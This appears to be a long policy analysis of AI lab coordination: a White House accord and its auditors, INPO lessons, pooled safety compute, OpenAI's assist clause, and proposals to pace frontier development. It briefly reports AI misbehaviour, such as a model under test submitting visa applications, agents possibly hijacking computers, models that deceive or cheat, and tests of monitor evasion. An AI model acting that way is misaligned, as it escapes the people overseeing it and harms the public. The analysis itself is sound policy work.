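The accord contains no capability threshold, common test or penalty. The signed text had no deadlines and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race. Each company's auditors report to its board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find.

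The wording of the third layer is also a weakness. The auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. A lab could install a filter that stops only the crudest requests for help with weapons, and an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. An external audit is much more useful when someone outside the company also sets the standard.

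The accord's text gives no company the right to inspect another, although Scribner and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

The voluntary safety commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023 had a similar gap. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord partly fills this gap, since each company now has to find an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may do this work.

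### What has happened since

On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. An Anthropic incident prompted its first action. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that a State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications. By mid-October the task force had told labs to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

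On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

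The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards they will audit against. Those standards are also internal to each company, so there could be six different sets. The companies could use the accord's regular meetings to merge them into one, but they have not announced a shared standard.

The federal government has little power to make the labs write common safety standards. Under a June 2026 order, labs can give security agencies early access to their most capable models for cyber operations, but the government can't block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing of an industry accord, praised working with AI companies instead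 of regulating them.

| Arrangement | Shared wording | Common test | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul policies | In outline | No | Up to each company | None |
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes | No; each company defines measurable levels | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover |
| California's law | Yes, on what a framework must cover | No | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
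| White House Accord | Yes, on the four layers | No | An auditor that the company hires | None |

### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators in Ohio had made much the same mistake with a similar reactor, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

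By December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO writes standards for running plants well. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with those standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and few want theirs to rank last.

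Operators also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay if an accident at any plant causes damage that exceeds that plant's own insurance coverage. The charge can now exceed $150 million per reactor, so each operator has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work.

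The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports this system with its power to shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure was much more effective once the plant was earning nothing. INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left.

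Unplanned shutdowns at American plants fell steeply over the following two decades. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though the regulator also tightened its rules. Peer review still missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, and neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage.

Few of the conditions behind INPO's success hold for AI:

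- **Little competition.** Most operators had local monopolies, so an engineer from another company could walk through a plant without threatening its sales. Frontier labs compete for the same customers. They could use embedded evaluators instead of rivals' staff, but would lose some of the expertise.
- **A shared fate.** An accident at one lab could bring strict rules or public anger down on all of them, and this does hold for AI. But no lab has to pay for another's accident. A common fund like the nuclear one would give labs a financial reason to care how careful their rivals are.
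- **An insurer with leverage.** A plant could hardly operate without insurance. AI labs have no mutual insurer that can demand good grades.
- **A regulator that can close a plant.** The EU comes nearest, with its power to fine companies and restrict models on its market. The American government can't even block a release.
- **Agreed measures of safety.** Everyone can count unplanned shutdowns. The labs don't yet agree on what counts as help with a biological weapon.

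A regulator seems the most important of these. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points to two other American industries that write their own rules under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, the brokers' organisation that would be the model for the Standards Authority, and a federal energy regulator oversees NERC, the industry-led body that sets reliability rules for the power grid.

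NERC's history shows how long the last step, enforcement, can take. Its rules were voluntary when a blackout hit about 50 million people in August 2003. Congress provided for binding rules in 2005, but they did not take effect until 2007. The process took almost four years even though the industry already had standards and experts to apply them.

A Standards Authority without such backing could still usefully write the common test. Companies can do this without a law, and governments could adopt the test later. California's legislators did much the same when they built on the labs' own policies.

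### Objections to common standards

A standard that every company can accept may require too little of them. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord has no thresholds, which may well be because every company had to agree to it. A weak standard can even do harm if a careless lab uses it to reassure customers.

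But a minimum standard is mainly meant to change the behaviour of the least careful company, and the others can do more. Brookings suggests setting higher tiers as well as a minimum, so that the market can reward companies for exceeding it. INPO's grades work similarly, since a plant that passes easily can still compete for a 1. If the labs' auditors published grades instead of only confirming that controls work, customers and job candidates could compare the labs. That would also help the race to the top that Amodei hopes for.

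Another worry is that large labs will write rules that keep small ones out. An audit costs much the same for large and small companies. If it cost $5 million, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. Large labs that write the rules also know them first. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the leading AI companies and kept it private, which upset smaller labs.

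Secret safety standards are hard to defend because a small company can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the standards protect the public or the incumbents. Some test questions have to stay secret so that models aren't trained on them, but the thresholds and procedure can be published. Founding labs could also give smaller companies and independent experts seats on any body that writes standards.

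The cost is harder to deal with. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, which spares start-ups but could also spare a small company with a dangerous model. Distillation makes that more likely because it lets a company approach frontier performance cheaply. A fairer rule would base a developer's duties on what its model can do. Every developer would run a cheap screening test, and only those whose models came near a capability threshold would need the full audit. Shared open tools like Petri would lower the cost further.

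The last objection is that a fixed test goes out of date. Labs may train for it, models may learn to recognise it, and new dangers may appear that it doesn't cover. Faster AI research would make this worse. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the reactor changes little between visits, whereas a lab may release several generations of models in that time.

The European Code partly solves this by requiring each company to always have at least one risk level that its model has not reached, so the company must define a new level when its model reaches the top one. All twelve policies that METR compared also provide for updates, but companies can use updates to weaken a policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one careful lab would not help if others carried on.

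A good standard would therefore make the testing procedure harder to change than the test questions. It could specify who tests a model, how early they get access, how hard they try to bring out its abilities and who sees the results, while letting a technical group replace the questions as often as necessary. It could also require an outside body to approve any change that makes a threshold easier to meet.

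## Pooling compute and doing research jointly

A lab can meet a strict safety standard only if somebody has worked out how to make its models safe enough, and that takes researchers and compute. Labs can supply these in several ways, which are often all called "pooling" but require very different things of a lab.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides how to use it | Who owns the results | Where it breaks |
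|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving some of a lab's own compute for safety | The lab's chips and staff | The lab's managers | The lab | Product teams want the same chips, and outsiders can't check the share |
| Helping outside researchers | Money, compute or access to models | Whoever runs the grants, within limits the lab sets on access | Usually the researchers, who publish | The sums are small, and outsiders rarely get inside the strongest models |
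| Owning a fund or laboratory together | Fees, compute, staff on loan | A board of members or an administrator | The members, or the researchers they fund | Members hold back their best people and knowledge |
| Merging efforts when one lab is close to transformative AI | Potentially everything | The leading lab, on terms the others negotiate | Mostly the leading lab | A lab has to admit that it is behind |

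### A share of each lab's own compute

If several labs each reserve the same fraction of their chips for their own safety teams, none falls behind the others by doing so. The labs do not directly share anything under this arrangement.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on its own. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on this work over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.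 Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI has since said that the promise was for AI safety work in general, not for that team specifically. Without a published breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise in that broader sense.

The commitment was also weaker than it looked, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total kept growing. For example, if the total had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 7% of OpenAI's compute after one year and 2% after two. No one told the team how to spread the compute over the four years, either. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

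To check a promise, outsiders would need a current total, a definition of safety work and someone to do the counting. Anthropic has started on this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and said outside evaluators embedded at the company would monitor such figures. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

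The racing labs in Gan's model put 5% of all their compute into safety and 50% into capability research, so safety gets about 9% of their research compute. Anthropic's figure is lower, but it covers one week and rests on the company's own definition of safety work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. The share of compute a lab gives to safety therefore doesn't show how good its safety work is.

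Some people want a minimum share anyway. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs promise now to give safety 25% of their compute once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs.

Labs might agree to this because it requires nothing of them today. But the trigger, a score of 205, comes late. The best public model scored 174 in November 2026, and one forecast that ptd cites expects AI that outdoes top human experts at about 210. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, labs would reach 205 only about four months before 210, leaving them very little time to find good uses for a quarter of their chips.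 ptd concedes that the demand looks like "a bad joke" beside stricter plans, but thinks it could set a precedent.

Labs would also have to decide where to take the compute from. If they take it from capability research, new models arrive later. If they take it from customers, they lose income but can keep to their release schedule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that taking it from customers could still cut a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%.

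### Help for researchers outside the labs

Outside researchers can pursue ideas that no lab has a commercial reason to fund, and they usually publish their findings. The largest programme backed by several frontier labs is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. Early backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, the Canadian government's safety institute and several charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that AWS and Anthropic would also provide compute.

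OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million and the total passed £27 million. In explaining its grant, OpenAI wrote that no single organisation can ensure that human-level general AI is safe and benefits everyone. The project offers up to £1 million per grant, and its first round supported more than 60 projects, so the average was roughly £450,000.

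A government institute runs the programme, so no contributor can steer all the money towards its own interests. The programme is not fully independent of the companies, though, since Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, sits on its advisory board.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a larger pledge of $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety of AI agents. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) explains that researchers will get computing capacity from British cloud companies, not cash. This helps university groups that lack chips, but only a frontier model's developer can let them look inside the model.

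For some questions, access to frontier models may matter more than money. Chen and colleagues' AI agents developed their fixes on small open models, and Anthropic's weak-supervision result did not carry over cleanly to larger models. An outside team with ample compute could spend months improving a method that fails on the models people use.

### A fund or laboratory that rivals own together

The labs already have a small common fund. The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. It pays independent researchers to study how to test frontier models and reduce their dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund chose its latest group of projects from more than 100 proposals.

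One of its grants helped the non-profit SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. A common fund suits this kind of test because every lab needs one, none gains much by owning it, and customers and regulators have more reason to trust a test written by an outsider.

The fund is less independent than when it began, because the labs' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, now oversees its grants for research that may embarrass the labs. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally ran the fund at arm's length from the companies. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum has managed the money itself since then.

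A jointly owned laboratory would be a much bigger step, and no frontier labs appear to have announced one in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are instead working together on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information reports they plan to create without government oversight. It would write tests rather than do research on shared chips.

Fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech, a joint laboratory, in 1987, when Japanese rivals were overtaking them. The federal government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent it engineers, who made up more than half of its technical staff.

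Sematech's members soon proved unwilling to share their best manufacturing methods, so the consortium moved to problems they had in common, mainly improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. Frontier labs would probably do the same. They could work together on tests, monitoring software and secure hardware, and keep their training methods private.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by around $300 million. If the companies had been duplicating one another's work, this was a real saving. For AI safety, a similar cut could be a loss, because a lab might pay its fee to the joint laboratory and shrink its own safety team. Members could guard against this by promising to keep up their internal safety work, but they would then need the kind of measurement that Anthropic has only just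 begun to publish.

### What 1% would buy

All these funds are tiny compared with the industry's spending. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). These total about $740 billion, 1% of which is $7.4 billion.

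| Programme | Size | How many times it fits into $7.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | About 740 |
| Alignment Project, all contributors | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | About 200 |
| OpenAI's part of the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | About 990 |
| Nvidia's pledge | About $50 million a year in computing capacity | About 150 |

The two funds and one year of Nvidia's pledge add up to about $96 million, or 0.013% of the $740 billion.

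The comparison exaggerates the gap in some respects. It leaves out labs' own safety research, which is probably worth far more than these funds. Much of the $740 billion also pays for buildings and chips that serve ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Still, the four companies could lend out spare capacity whether or not they build frontier models, as AWS does for the Alignment Project.

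Researchers may not be able to use that much compute. $7.4 billion would pay for about 5,500 grants of £1 million each, while the Alignment Project's first round made just over 60. There aren't enough experienced safety researchers to take up that many grants. AI agents could use some of the compute to do research without them, but only on faults that people already know how to measure. A common fund several times the present size looks easy to justify, but one a hundred times the present size would need more experienced researchers than there are now and tests that don't yet exist.

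### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The most drastic kind of pooling would come near the end of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise is often called the assist clause. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

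It feared a late-stage race with no time for safety precautions. If the second-placed lab stops competing and helps the leader, the leader can slow down with less risk of losing its lead, and gains people and chips for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the clause both removes a racer and reduces enmity.

The current status of the assist clause is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California's attorney general that requires the new for-profit company to publish the charter. The memorandum describes the charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, counted the clause among the commitments that survived.

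Six months later OpenAI published new principles without the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. The 2018 text was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The agreement with California doesn't settle whether the promise still holds, because it requires OpenAI only to publish the promise, not to keep it. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making certain changes, such as to its legal mission, but this requirement doesn't cover changes to the charter.

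Other parts of the agreement would matter if OpenAI wanted to act on the clause. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. That weakens the usual objection that a company can't help a rival at its investors' expense, if the directors treat the decision as a safety question. The non-profit that controls the company would have to give written approval for a sale of material assets.

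(A separate clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI. It would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) found that it appeared to lapse in April 2026. It had nothing to do with helping rivals.)

OpenAI does not appear to have acknowledged that any rival has met the condition, and the wording makes it easy to avoid ever doing so. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious, how close it is to AGI and what counts as AGI, and the two-year odds are only an example of a trigger. The rival must also be ahead, and in November 2026 Epoch AI found OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models roughly level. Suppose Anthropic had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 50% chance. No forecaster could reliably tell those figures apart, so each company could sincerely believe it was ahead and the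 other should help.

Timing makes this worse, because a lab that invoked the clause would be telling investors, customers and staff that it expected to lose, just when the potential rewards looked largest. People inside the labs now discuss odds and dates much like those in the clause. Jack Clark, for example, puts the chance of a model that fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, though that is a different milestone from the one in the clause.

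A workable version would need an outside panel to judge who is ahead, a trigger based on agreed tests, and terms for staff, chips and investors. The most urgent requirement is that the labs settle those terms before any of them knows who will lead. Two labs that are roughly level can both gain from insuring each other against coming second, but a clear leader has no reason to sign.

### One laboratory for everyone

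More ambitious plans would give the work to a new institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" along the lines of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Governments and companies would give its researchers compute and access to advanced models, and it would do only safety research. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI, and its member countries would ban such work everywhere else.

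Either version could prevent some duplicated work. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their reasoning, and each had to find and investigate the error itself. Researchers in a shared laboratory could solve such a problem once. They could also test a method on several companies' strongest models and quickly learn whether it works beyond the model it was designed for. Neither outside researchers nor a single lab can do this today.

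But researchers can also learn more when there are several labs. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning and Anthropic relies on it much less, so each lab's work partly tests the other's approach. A single lab with one director and one budget might choose the wrong approach and have nobody left to show that it was wrong. It could keep rival teams, but pooling would then save less.

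Pooling would also have mixed effects on security. A government could defend one site more heavily than five, and fewer people would handle the models, but a thief who got in would get everything. The Manhattan Project gathered America's atomic bomb designers at a guarded site in New Mexico, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

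The most serious objection to a joint laboratory that builds the frontier models itself is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and competitors could no longer limit what they did. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers merging the American efforts into one. It finds the effects on racing and security uncertain, but expects a merger to concentrate power and opposes it. In April 2026, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". That reasoning also counts against OpenAI's own assist clause, which would bring the leading projects together.

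A safety-only laboratory avoids most of that danger, but it can't fully separate safety work from capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models both better behaved and far more useful. Measurements can also reveal secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep from rivals. Scientists on loan from rival labs would see such material every day and later return to their employers.

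The members could limit these leaks by giving the joint laboratory its own test models, well behind the frontier, and deliberately training faults such as deception into them. Researchers could publish everything they learned, and each member could then try the fixes privately on its own models. Sematech's members settled for a similar arrangement. This plan gives up the best reason for having a joint laboratory, direct work on the strongest models, but rivals could start without first agreeing on who would control the frontier.

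## Agreeing on a slower pace, and checking it

Safety teams need time to study each model properly before the next one arrives, so some lab leaders now argue that sharing methods is not enough and that capabilities should advance more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

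Sharing has limited value against such dangers because labs can share only what somebody has already worked out. Researchers need time to study models with faults that nobody can yet fix or even measure.

### The proposals so far

Calls for a pause go back to a 2023 open letter. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Also in 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that each lab test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and tell the other labs, which would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards.

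In its June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement*, 2026). It did not call for an immediate pause. Its main condition, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that several well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic also wanted clear rules for starting and ending a pause, and oversight that everyone trusts.

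The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked the US government to help develop the tools for this. In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic immediately promised to do.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
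3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

OpenAI has looked to governments to set the pace. It endorsed the July statement, and Lehane promised support for federal bills. But on 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested common limits on how capable labs' models may become before monitoring improves, and labs could begin setting these limits themselves.

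Eight days later, Amodei published five principles for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
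- All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has started on the fourth principle with a 14-day waiting period, which it calls an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

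### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment. Today's models are useful for this research because they can already deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. The extra time would also let outside evaluators confirm that safeguards work and let the public decide how it wants to use the technology. Anthropic says it is using its six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment.

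Pachocki expects the current ways of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. He suggests that labs wait until they have a specific result, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Outsiders could test whether such a monitor works, whereas "a year of alignment research" could pass without producing anything.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, even with AI systems doing much of the research. How long a slowdown needs to last largely determines who has to take part. American labs might manage a one-year slowdown among themselves, but nobody thinks they are many years ahead of China, so a long slowdown would have to include Chinese developers. Lifland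 would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

### What an agreement has to settle

Labs that agree to "slow down" still have to choose what to limit. They could cap the compute used in a training run, a model's test scores, the share of compute used for research, or the use of AI to do that research. They also have to agree on what triggers the limit, what ends it, and who judges compliance.

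The most detailed design, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), limits research compute. A lab logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that couldn't. Every two weeks or so, the lab publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

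In their example, a lab without a limit spends 66% of its compute on capability research. Under the limit, this falls to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The lab could therefore earn more during the slowdown, which should make the limit easier to accept than leaving chips idle. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research, so a lab can't escape the limit by relabeling a project as safety research. But the limit would also restrict methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models better behaved.

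| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | When the limit ends | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Research related to a dangerous ability | A model fails a safety test | Adequate safeguards are in place | Depends on the version of the scheme |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build later ones | A lab trains a significantly stronger model | After 60–90 days, unless an agency extends it | A government agency |
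| Pachocki's common limits | Pretraining loss and other measurements | A model reaches the limit | Monitoring reaches an agreed milestone | Not named |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of compute used for capability research | The agreement takes effect | For the parties to decide | An outside auditor |

Amodei's waiting period is easy to check because it ends on a fixed day, but it ends even if no one has learned anything by then. Pachocki's version gives labs a reason to do the safety work, since they can't proceed without it. It also gives them a reason to announce success too early, so it depends much more on whoever judges whether the work has succeeded.

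### How limits on compute and loss can miss progress

A cap on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier, though it looks like the simplest limit because outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that figure, which California's law uses to define a frontier model, would have stopped none of those models.

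Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a lab that had never exceeded the cap could build a model that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. A fixed cap would therefore have to fall by two-thirds each year just to hold capabilities still. (The strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.)

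Pachocki's measure avoids this problem because it is based on results. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses that loss as a number of equally likely choices. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

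OpenAI's models have recently been approaching that range much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that their log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 per year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's o3 had a log-perplexity of about 0.90. A drop from there to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one, and OpenAI's newest models are already part of the way there.

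Kaplan objects that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
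| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It might also have encouraged labs to use smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards, which could be less safe. Three generations of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, as their scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss barely changed.

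Labs also can't compare their losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the second has a loss per token almost 30% lower. Labs could fix this by measuring total loss on the same text and dividing it by the text's length in characters.

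Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, which is progress that labs discover during a slowdown and save for later. A lab that left the agreement could use all of it immediately, and someone who stole it could use it even before then. Compute limits and waiting periods have similar problems. Even so, they would welcome a perplexity limit, because a flawed standard can be improved and some delay is better than none.

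Kaplan would combine three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better than any single measure because all three together would be harder for a lab to game, but it also gives a referee more to argue about. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal and had asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree less than it seems from the exchange.

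The last of Kaplan's measurements is probably the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but it is also the least developed. Anthropic proposed in September that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and how well people can oversee those systems and intervene. IT之家 put Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development at 26%. Other labs would have to measure their share the same way before the labs could set a common limit.

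### How much time a waiting period would buy

A waiting period limits the use of AI in research without requiring anyone to measure how useful the AI is. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. Häggström optimistically assumes that self-improvement will become really dangerous only after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

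Six waits of 60 days would delay research by less than their total of almost a year, because a lab can carry on during each wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) allow for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* by using a model from the AI Futures Project. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones.

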